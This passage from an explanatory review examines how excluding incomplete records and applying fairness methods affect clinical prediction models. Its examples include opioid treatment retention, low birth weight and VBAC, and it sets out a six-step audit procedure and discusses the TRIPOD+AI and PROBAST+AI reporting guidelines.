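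The scoring favors the evolved weights. Saini and colleagues trained 1,000 models for each method in each run, and scored the method by the range of good compromises those models reached on the test data. The models with evolved weights had many different sets of weights, while the models for each of the other methods differed only in their random starting points. A clinic has to pick one model before it sees the results. Saini and colleagues also warn that a model can equalize positive predictions by making predictions worse for everyone. They don't report scores for separate racial groups. In describing the postpartum data, they don't say what they did with blank fields, but they do say that they left out women who had a stillbirth.

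**Opioid treatment.** Wang, Vivas-Valencia and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Fairness in Machine Learning Models for Predicting Treatment Retention*, tested reweighing on real records. They used 366,825 episodes of outpatient medication treatment for opioid addiction in the United States from 2015 to 2019, and predicted which patients would leave early. Black patients did so in 60% of episodes and white patients in 53%. These are the results for the most accurate of four models, a set of gradient-boosted decision trees:

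| | Black, before | Black, after | White, before | White, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left early, but the model did not flag them | 21% | 39% | 44% | 40% |
| Stayed, but the model flagged them | 57% | 37% | 30% | 34% |

Reweighing nearly closed both gaps and lowered overall accuracy only from 62.6% to 62.5%. At these rates, the model would miss about 6,300 more Black patients and about 6,400 fewer white patients across the whole dataset, much as in the simulations. This change would hurt Black patients if being flagged leads to help with transport or extra counseling, but benefit them if it leads to unwelcome monitoring.

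Reweighing by age had an even larger effect on a second prediction, whether a patient would stay for more than 180 days. Among patients over 55 who stayed that long, the share the model identified fell from 67% to 28% after reweighing. Leaving race out of the predictors was no substitute for reweighing, since it only narrowed the gap in false alarm rates between Black and white patients from 27 percentage points to 16.

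Wang and colleagues kept most incomplete records by dropping any field that was blank for more than 20% of patients and adding an "unknown" category to the other fields. Only 35% of the patients with unknown education left early, compared with 54% of all patients, so deleting their records would have made early departure look more common than it was. In birth records, deletion instead makes deaths and preterm births look less common. But they restricted the dataset to Black and white patients because the other racial groups were small, so reweighting cannot represent those groups in the models.

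### Fairness methods for low birth weight

The evaluation closest to birth certificate models compared other fairness methods. Brown and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Models for Low Birth Weight*, linked Arkansas birth certificates from 2014 to 2022 with insurance claims. Low birth weight affected 14.3% of births to Black mothers in their test data, 7.3% of births to white mothers and 7.1% of births to Hispanic mothers. They tried six changes to a standard model:

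- training a separate model for each race
- removing race from the predictors
- *upsampling*, which duplicates records until every racial group has the same number of births
- setting a separate risk threshold for each race, in combination with the standard model, the model without race, and the upsampled model.

None of the changes improved the AUC for any group. All six raised accuracy for Black women, but five significantly lowered sensitivity, the share of low-birth-weight babies that the model identifies. The standard model with separate thresholds had the largest changes. Its accuracy for Black women rose from 51% to 74%, while its sensitivity fell from 82% to 57%. Under these thresholds, a Black woman needed a higher predicted risk than a white woman to qualify for help.

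For every 10,000 Black mothers, that change would lead to about 370 more missed low-birth-weight babies and about 2,600 fewer false alarms. Accuracy improved because it counts both kinds of error equally. Brown and colleagues argue that a false alarm does little harm if it leads to an offer of extra support, and they recommend the standard model over all six alternatives.

Of the six changes, only upsampling did not significantly lower sensitivity for Black women. It is also the closest to inverse-probability weighting, because it changes how much each group counts without changing the rate of low birth weight within the group. Reweighing would change the rate within each group but keep the group's total weight the same. By Ionescu and colleagues' formula, with an overall rate of 9.0%, it would multiply the predicted odds for Black women by about 0.59, so a Black woman with a true risk of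 20% would get a prediction of about 13%.

Brown and colleagues excluded few births because of blank fields. They gave a "missing" category to any variable that was blank on at least 1% of records, and deleted only 960 births (0.5%) for other gaps. They excluded far more, 83,909 births (29.8%), because the mother did not have at least one month of Medicaid or private coverage in the state's claims database. The comparison of the six changes also left out 9,178 births to mothers in smaller racial groups or of unknown race, because those groups had too few births to train a separate model.

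The 83,909 excluded births still have birth certificates, so a researcher could estimate each woman's chance of having coverage from her certificate and weight the covered women accordingly. This could work for women whose employers' plans did not report to the database, since many similar women are in the data. It would work badly for women with no insurance, because almost none of them would have a claims record to weight.

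## Auditing a model for exclusion effects

Anand's VBAC model left out 12.9% of the women who had tried labor because their records had blank fields, and nobody has checked whether the model works as well for them. The natality file still contains the removed records, so researchers could use it to do much of that check.

The audit below has six steps, starting with simple counts. To audit the VBAC model, an auditor would need the public natality files for 2017 to 2023, the exact list of 47 predictors, and the rules Anand's code used to mark a field as missing.

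### 1. Count each group before and after every exclusion

The counts should cover race, education, insurance and region, with a separate row for "unknown" in each. Acitores Cortina and colleagues recommend publishing such counts for race and ethnicity. The main figure to check is the share of each group that is excluded, because those shares can differ widely while the make-up of the sample hardly changes, as in Thornton and colleagues' data.

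Counting exclusions by group reveals unequal losses, but it can't show whether the excluded women had different outcomes from those who were kept. A filter that removes 10% of every group may still remove the highest-risk women in one of them.

For the VBAC model, the public file has race, education and source of payment but not region, which Anand lists among the predictors. Regional counts after the filter require the version of the file with geography, because CDC's WONDER tool can't apply a filter on 47 fields. The breastfeeding flag that marks California in 2024 might partly substitute for region if the auditor first checks which other states failed to report the item in each earlier year.

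### 2. Find the field that causes most of the loss

For each field, the auditor counts the records that lack only that field. These births would return to the sample if the researcher dropped the field from the model. Marital status had a notably high count in Kosko and colleagues' sample.

The method fails when fields are missing from the same records. If the father's age and race are always missing together, neither is ever the only gap, and both appear harmless. Repeating the count with related fields removed as a set, such as everything about the father, fixes this. A small loss of records may also matter more than a large one if it falls mostly on one group, so this step also needs the counts by race and insurance.

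On the VBAC data, three reruns of the filter would be informative:

- requiring only the 29 predictors that the neural network and XGBoost used, to count the women removed for fields those models don't need
- leaving out total weight gain
- treating a blank marital status as its own category, which would show whether the original filter removed California.

### 3. Compare outcomes in kept and removed records

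An auditor can compare outcomes between the records the filter removed and those it kept, using only the outcome and a marker for whether each record was removed. If the outcomes differ greatly, the model may have learned the wrong level of risk.

A difference between the included and excluded women doesn't prove that the exclusion biased the model, because the model may already account for that difference through facts such as age. Comparing women of similar age and birth history rules out some of these explanations. Equal totals don't prove the model is safe either, since errors in different groups can cancel out.

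The VBAC audit would use the method-of-delivery field. It should also count women with one or two earlier cesareans who had another cesarean and whose trial-of-labor field is blank, because they are not in Anand's sample of 738,242. Counting all of them as failed attempts would give the lowest possible success rate, and leaving them all out would give the highest.

### 4. Test a reduced model on the removed records

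The full model can't score a woman whose record lacks one of its predictors, so the auditor trains a reduced model on the kept records, using only fields that nearly every record has. The auditor then uses the reduced model to predict outcomes for two groups, the removed women and a set of kept women held back from training.

Suppose a reduced model of low birth weight predicts 80 cases per 1,000 births among both the held-back and the removed births. The actual rate is 80 per 1,000 among the held-back births but 110 among the removed ones. The removed births are then riskier than their recorded data suggest, and the full model may underestimate risk for women like them.

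The test can't identify the cause. Whether a record is complete may depend on the outcome itself, which would bias the full model. Or the removed women may be more likely to have a risk factor that the reduced model leaves out, such as a high pre-pregnancy weight. In that case, the full model might have predicted correctly if their weight had been recorded.

A variation tests whether the risk factors work differently in the removed records. The auditor trains the reduced model again on only those records and checks whether its coefficients differ from the original ones by more than chance would explain. The nuMoM2b abstract on preterm birth did not include this test. The VBAC filter removed 95,213 women, which is enough to train a separate model.

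The VBAC version could use the mother's age, the number of earlier births and cesareans, and the checkboxes for diabetes and high blood pressure. An unticked box might mean "not recorded", and the reduced model would still have that weakness.

### 5. Report performance by group, with intervals

The auditor sets aside test records before applying any filter, and reports AUC, calibration and false negatives for every group, including "unknown". Each figure needs a confidence interval. The auditor also has to choose a rule for filling blanks, and should report results separately for the women whose records needed it.

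AUC alone is not enough for an audit, because models with similar AUCs can make very different errors. Anand's logistic regression and neural network had similar AUCs, but at the thresholds used, the logistic regression identified 97% of the women who delivered vaginally and 13% of those who had a repeat cesarean, while the neural network identified 59% and 75%. A clinic using the logistic regression would encourage almost everyone to try labor, and a clinic using the neural network would discourage many women who would have delivered vaginally. The audit should therefore report how often the model wrongly predicts a cesarean and how often it wrongly predicts a vaginal birth, for each group.

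The neural network's predictions are probably poorly calibrated overall, because Anand gave extra weight to the less common outcome in training and describes no later correction. If the weights made the two outcomes count equally, a woman with a true 80% chance of a vaginal birth would get a prediction of about 59%. An auditor should correct this shift for all women before comparing groups. Otherwise it would obscure any difference between groups that the filter had caused.

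Measuring performance by group can detect a gap but doesn't identify its cause. The model may do worse for a group because the filter removed many of its members, its outcomes are harder to predict, or its records contain more errors.

### 6. Repeat the analysis with other ways of handling blanks

The last step is to retrain the model once with "unknown" categories, once with multiple imputation, and once with blanks left in for XGBoost, then score every version on the same unfiltered test set. If the gap between two groups appears only when incomplete records are deleted, the deletion probably caused it. If the gap barely changes, either the blanks matter little or every method relies on the same wrong assumption, for example that the recorded facts explain why fields are missing. The VBAC audit would need no new data for this step, only the records that Anand removed.

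An auditor also has to decide what to do with blanks, so the same check applies to the audit itself. A fairness evaluation outside obstetrics shows how much that choice can matter. In *Anterior's Approach to Fairness Evaluation of Automated Prior Authorization System*, Selvaraj, Mahmoud and Iravane (2026) tested software that their own company sells to health insurers. The software handles prior authorization, which is an insurer's approval of a treatment before it takes place. It reads a patient's documents and recommends either approval or review by a person. The evaluation compared these recommendations with nurses' decisions in 7,166 cases and counted any disagreement as an error, which gave an error rate of about 6%.

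Selvaraj and colleagues compared error rates between groups, adjusting for the insurer's guideline and one other characteristic at a time. They set a tolerance of 5 percentage points in advance. If the whole 95% interval for a difference lay within that tolerance, they concluded there was no meaningful difference. If the interval crossed either limit, the result was inconclusive.

Race was missing from 86.9% of cases, and socioeconomic status, inferred from insurance type, was missing from 65.2%. The main analysis included cases with a missing adjustment characteristic, coded as "Unknown", and a repeat of the analysis excluded them.

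| Groups compared | Adjusted for guideline and | Interval with "Unknown" kept (points) | Interval with "Unknown" dropped (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women and men | age | −0.6 to 1.6 | −0.6 to 1.9 |
| Women and men | race | −0.7 to 1.7 | −3.3 to 3.9 |
| Ages 22–50 and 51 or over | race | −0.9 to 1.6 | −3.0 to 5.5 |
| Lower and higher socioeconomic status | race | −2.6 to 2.3 | −8.4 to 12.7 |
| Non-white and white | socioeconomic status | −5.8 to 4.7 | −12.7 to 4.2 |

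The findings of no meaningful difference by sex, age and socioeconomic status held when the adjustment did not involve race. When it did involve race, dropping the unknown cases left too few to support the findings for age and socioeconomic status. The comparison between white and non-white patients was inconclusive in every adjusted analysis and became much less certain after adjustment for socioeconomic status. Selvaraj and colleagues write that adjusting for race made the sex comparison more precise, but in their results its interval widened from 2.4 points to 7.2.

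Keeping the patients whose race was unknown made the intervals narrower. But those patients, 87% of the total, all fall into a single "Unknown" category, so the analysis can't adjust for race among them and mostly ignores it.

Both versions also drop every case in which the characteristic being compared is missing. The comparison by race therefore uses about 920 cases, and Selvaraj and colleagues give no error rate for the rest. Based on their counts, the software disagreed with the nurse in an estimated 7.2% of cases with a recorded race and 5.9% of the others. Chance could explain this difference, but it is the study's most direct evidence on whether patients without a recorded race fared differently, and a table with an "unknown" row would have shown it.

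### When the missing field defines the group

An audit by race requires each person's race, which may be the missing field. How much this matters depends on the share of values missing. Suppose a model misses 3,000 of 10,000 low-birth-weight babies in one education group, and another 200 such babies have mothers with no recorded education. Even if all 200 belong to the group, its false negative rate lies between 29.4% and 31.4%. With 87% of values missing, the same calculation would give a range too wide to use.

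Birth records are usually closer to the first case, since education and source of payment are rarely blank. For race, the auditor has to use NCHS's imputation flag to make an "unknown" group.

The "unknown" group is worth auditing even if its makeup is unclear, because its members also go to clinics and can be harmed by a model that performs poorly for them. But results for the group as a whole can't show differences by race. A model could work well for white women with unrecorded race and badly for Black women with unrecorded race, while its average performance looked acceptable. Imputing race for the audit only partly solves this.

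### When the group is small

Estimates for small groups are unstable, and a long table of groups will contain some gaps due to chance. With 50 comparisons at the usual 5% level, about two or three would look significant even if the model performed equally well for every group.

That is a good reason to report intervals for the groups rather than leave them out. With a tolerance band, an audit can conclude that there is a meaningful gap, that there is no meaningful gap, or that there isn't enough data to tell. Selvaraj and colleagues also calculated statistical power, the chance that a test would detect a real 5-point difference. Their comparison by race had 51% power, well below the 80% they required. The unadjusted interval fell just inside the tolerance band, but they still called the result inconclusive.

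They merged all non-white patients into one group to get enough cases, but still had only 164. Merging makes the estimate more stable, but it can hide a high error rate in one group if the rate in another is low. They also counted wrong approvals and unnecessary referrals to a reviewer in a single error rate, so a group with more delays from unnecessary referrals and fewer wrong approvals could have the same error rate as everyone else.

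The VBAC data are large enough to avoid most of these compromises. The neural network wrongly predicted a cesarean for 41% of the women who delivered vaginally. If the true rate were the same in a small group and in the rest of the sample, the group would need about 1,000 women who delivered vaginally for an 80% chance that the interval for the difference fell within 5 points of zero. In Anand's test set, only groups with at least 1.1% of the women are that large. Five-fold cross-validation produces a prediction for every record, and pooling those predictions would lower the minimum to about 0.2% of the sample.

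### A bound for populations outside the data

An auditor of birth records can test the removed women directly. A hospital that trains a model on its own patients has no records for the rest of the country, and may know only some national totals. Liu and colleagues designed their upper bound on a model's error for this situation. It needs three inputs:

- the model and the sample, with each person's predictors, outcome and other characteristics
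- individual data from the target population on at least one known cause of selection, such as age or income
- the mean and variance in the target population of every other characteristic that might affect selection.

Let A stand for the known causes of selection and B for the remaining ones. X and Y are the predictors and the outcome, as before, and R = 1 now means that a person is in the sample. The bound is

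average loss in the population ≤ average over the sample of [w × φ × loss]

w = P(A) / P(A | R = 1)

φ = max over b of P(X, Y | A, B = b, R = 1) / P(X, Y | A, R = 1)

The loss can be any nonnegative measure of error. The factor w is an ordinary inverse-probability weight, up to a constant. For each combination of predictors and outcome, the factor φ is calculated as if everyone in the population had the value of B that makes that combination most common.

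A small example shows how cautious this bound is. Suppose 10% of women in a sample have little schooling and a 20% risk of the outcome, while the others have an 8% risk. Schooling is the only cause of selection, and the model leaves it out and predicts the average risk, 9.2%, for everyone. The average squared error in the sample is 0.084. If 30% of women in the population have little schooling, the true loss is 0.103, but the bound is 0.173. It combines the 20% of births with the outcome among women with little schooling and the 92% without it among everyone else. These add up to 112%, so no real population could reach the bound. In this example, a researcher who knew the 30% figure could calculate the loss exactly. The bound is for cases with several causes of selection, where the researcher knows the total for each but not how they combine.

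Finding B is the hard part. Liu and colleagues search for weights that match the population's known averages, repeat the search on 1,000 random resamples, and keep each characteristic whose estimated effect is reliably different from zero.

The method assumes that A and B explain the whole link between selection and the outcome, and it does not allow for the outcome itself affecting selection. On birth certificates, a baby's death may be the reason a field is blank, in which case the bound could be too low.

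#### Tests on All of Us

Liu and colleagues treated 255,612 participants in All of Us as the whole population and drew biased samples from it, selecting people with probabilities that depended on factors such as income, education and insurance. They trained models on these samples to predict conditions such as heart disease. Because they had the whole population, they could compare the bound with the true loss. They ran 30 prediction tasks with 20 random repeats each, and varied which causes of selection they treated as known.

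The bound was at or above the true loss, within a small tolerance, in 97% of cases. The best alternative, weighting by the known causes alone, gave a high enough estimate in only 82%. On average, the bound exceeded the true loss by 0.06 in log loss, which heavily penalizes confident wrong predictions. The tests included only tasks in which selection raised the loss by at least 0.03, so the bound's average margin was twice that minimum. A clinic that saw a large bound couldn't tell whether the model was failing or the bound was loose.

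Liu and colleagues then tested the bound on real selection, using patients from MIMIC-IV, a later version of the Boston hospital database, as the sample and All of Us as the population. The bound came close to the true loss for models of high blood pressure and type 2 diabetes.

Liu and colleagues started with the 628,664 participants in All of Us and removed those who lacked physical measurements, linked medical records or usable answers to the demographic questions, which left 41%. The 97% therefore describes how well the bound covers selection among people with fairly complete records. It gives no evidence about the 373,052 people removed, and an audit of complete-case filtering has to measure losses of that kind. For some of the remaining fields, Liu and colleagues kept blanks as a separate category, which is closer to what a birth model would need.

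Liu and colleagues leave bounds for subgroups to future work, so the method can't yet show whether a filter harmed one racial group more than another.

### What the reporting guidelines ask

Journals already have a checklist that covers part of this audit. Collins, Moons and colleagues (2024), in *TRIPOD+AI statement*, set out 27 items that any paper on a clinical prediction model should report, whether the model uses regression or machine learning. Several concern missing data and groups:

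- how the researchers handled missing data, and their reasons for omitting any
- whether data preparation was similar across sociodemographic groups
- the flow of participants through the study, including how many had the outcome
- the amount of missing data, and any differences between key demographic groups
- performance with confidence intervals, including for key subgroups
- how users should handle a predictor that is unavailable in practice.

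Anand's paper meets the first of these because it describes the deletion and gives sample size as the reason. It falls short on reporting performance, with no confidence intervals for its AUCs and no results by group. It also proposes a web tool for clinics but doesn't explain what the tool should do if a woman doesn't know her pre-pregnancy weight.

The checklist has no item for reporting the outcomes of the removed records or testing the model on them. A paper could follow every item and still leave out the third and fourth steps of the audit. Collins and colleagues describe the checklist as a guide to reporting, not a tool for judging quality.

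*PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025) has 34 questions for judging quality, 16 on how researchers developed a model and 18 on how they tested it. Both sets cover whether the inclusions and exclusions produced a representative dataset and whether the researchers handled participants with missing data appropriately. For the VBAC model, the answer on representativeness is probably "no information", because the paper doesn't describe the excluded women. Another question is whether developers who adjusted for an uncommon outcome recalibrated the model afterwards. Anand does not report recalibrating the VBAC model.

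One "no" answer doesn't automatically give a study a poor rating, so an assessor can decide that a 13% loss is tolerable. Moons and colleagues say that the tool addresses fairness throughout, but none of the 34 questions is directly about performance by group. They also distinguish bias, a systematic error in measured performance, from imprecision, which comes from a small test sample. An audit of a small group can have both problems.

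Compliance with earlier guidelines was weak. Moons and colleagues report that reviews consistently found most studies of AI prediction models poorly conducted and reported, partly because they mishandled missing data. Anand cites a review of 57 studies of VBAC prediction, in which most models had a high risk of bias and fell short of the original TRIPOD standard. For preeclampsia, a dangerous form of high blood pressure in pregnancy, *Machine Learning Prediction Models for Preeclampsia* used the older version of PROBAST because its reviewers expected a full assessment with the AI version to mostly record what the studies had failed to report.

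Rates of compliance with the 2024 checklist are harder to find. *Adherence to TRIPOD+AI guideline*, published by de Kanter, Kaul and colleagues in December 2025, provides a scoring system for measuring compliance, so systematic counts have had little time to appear.
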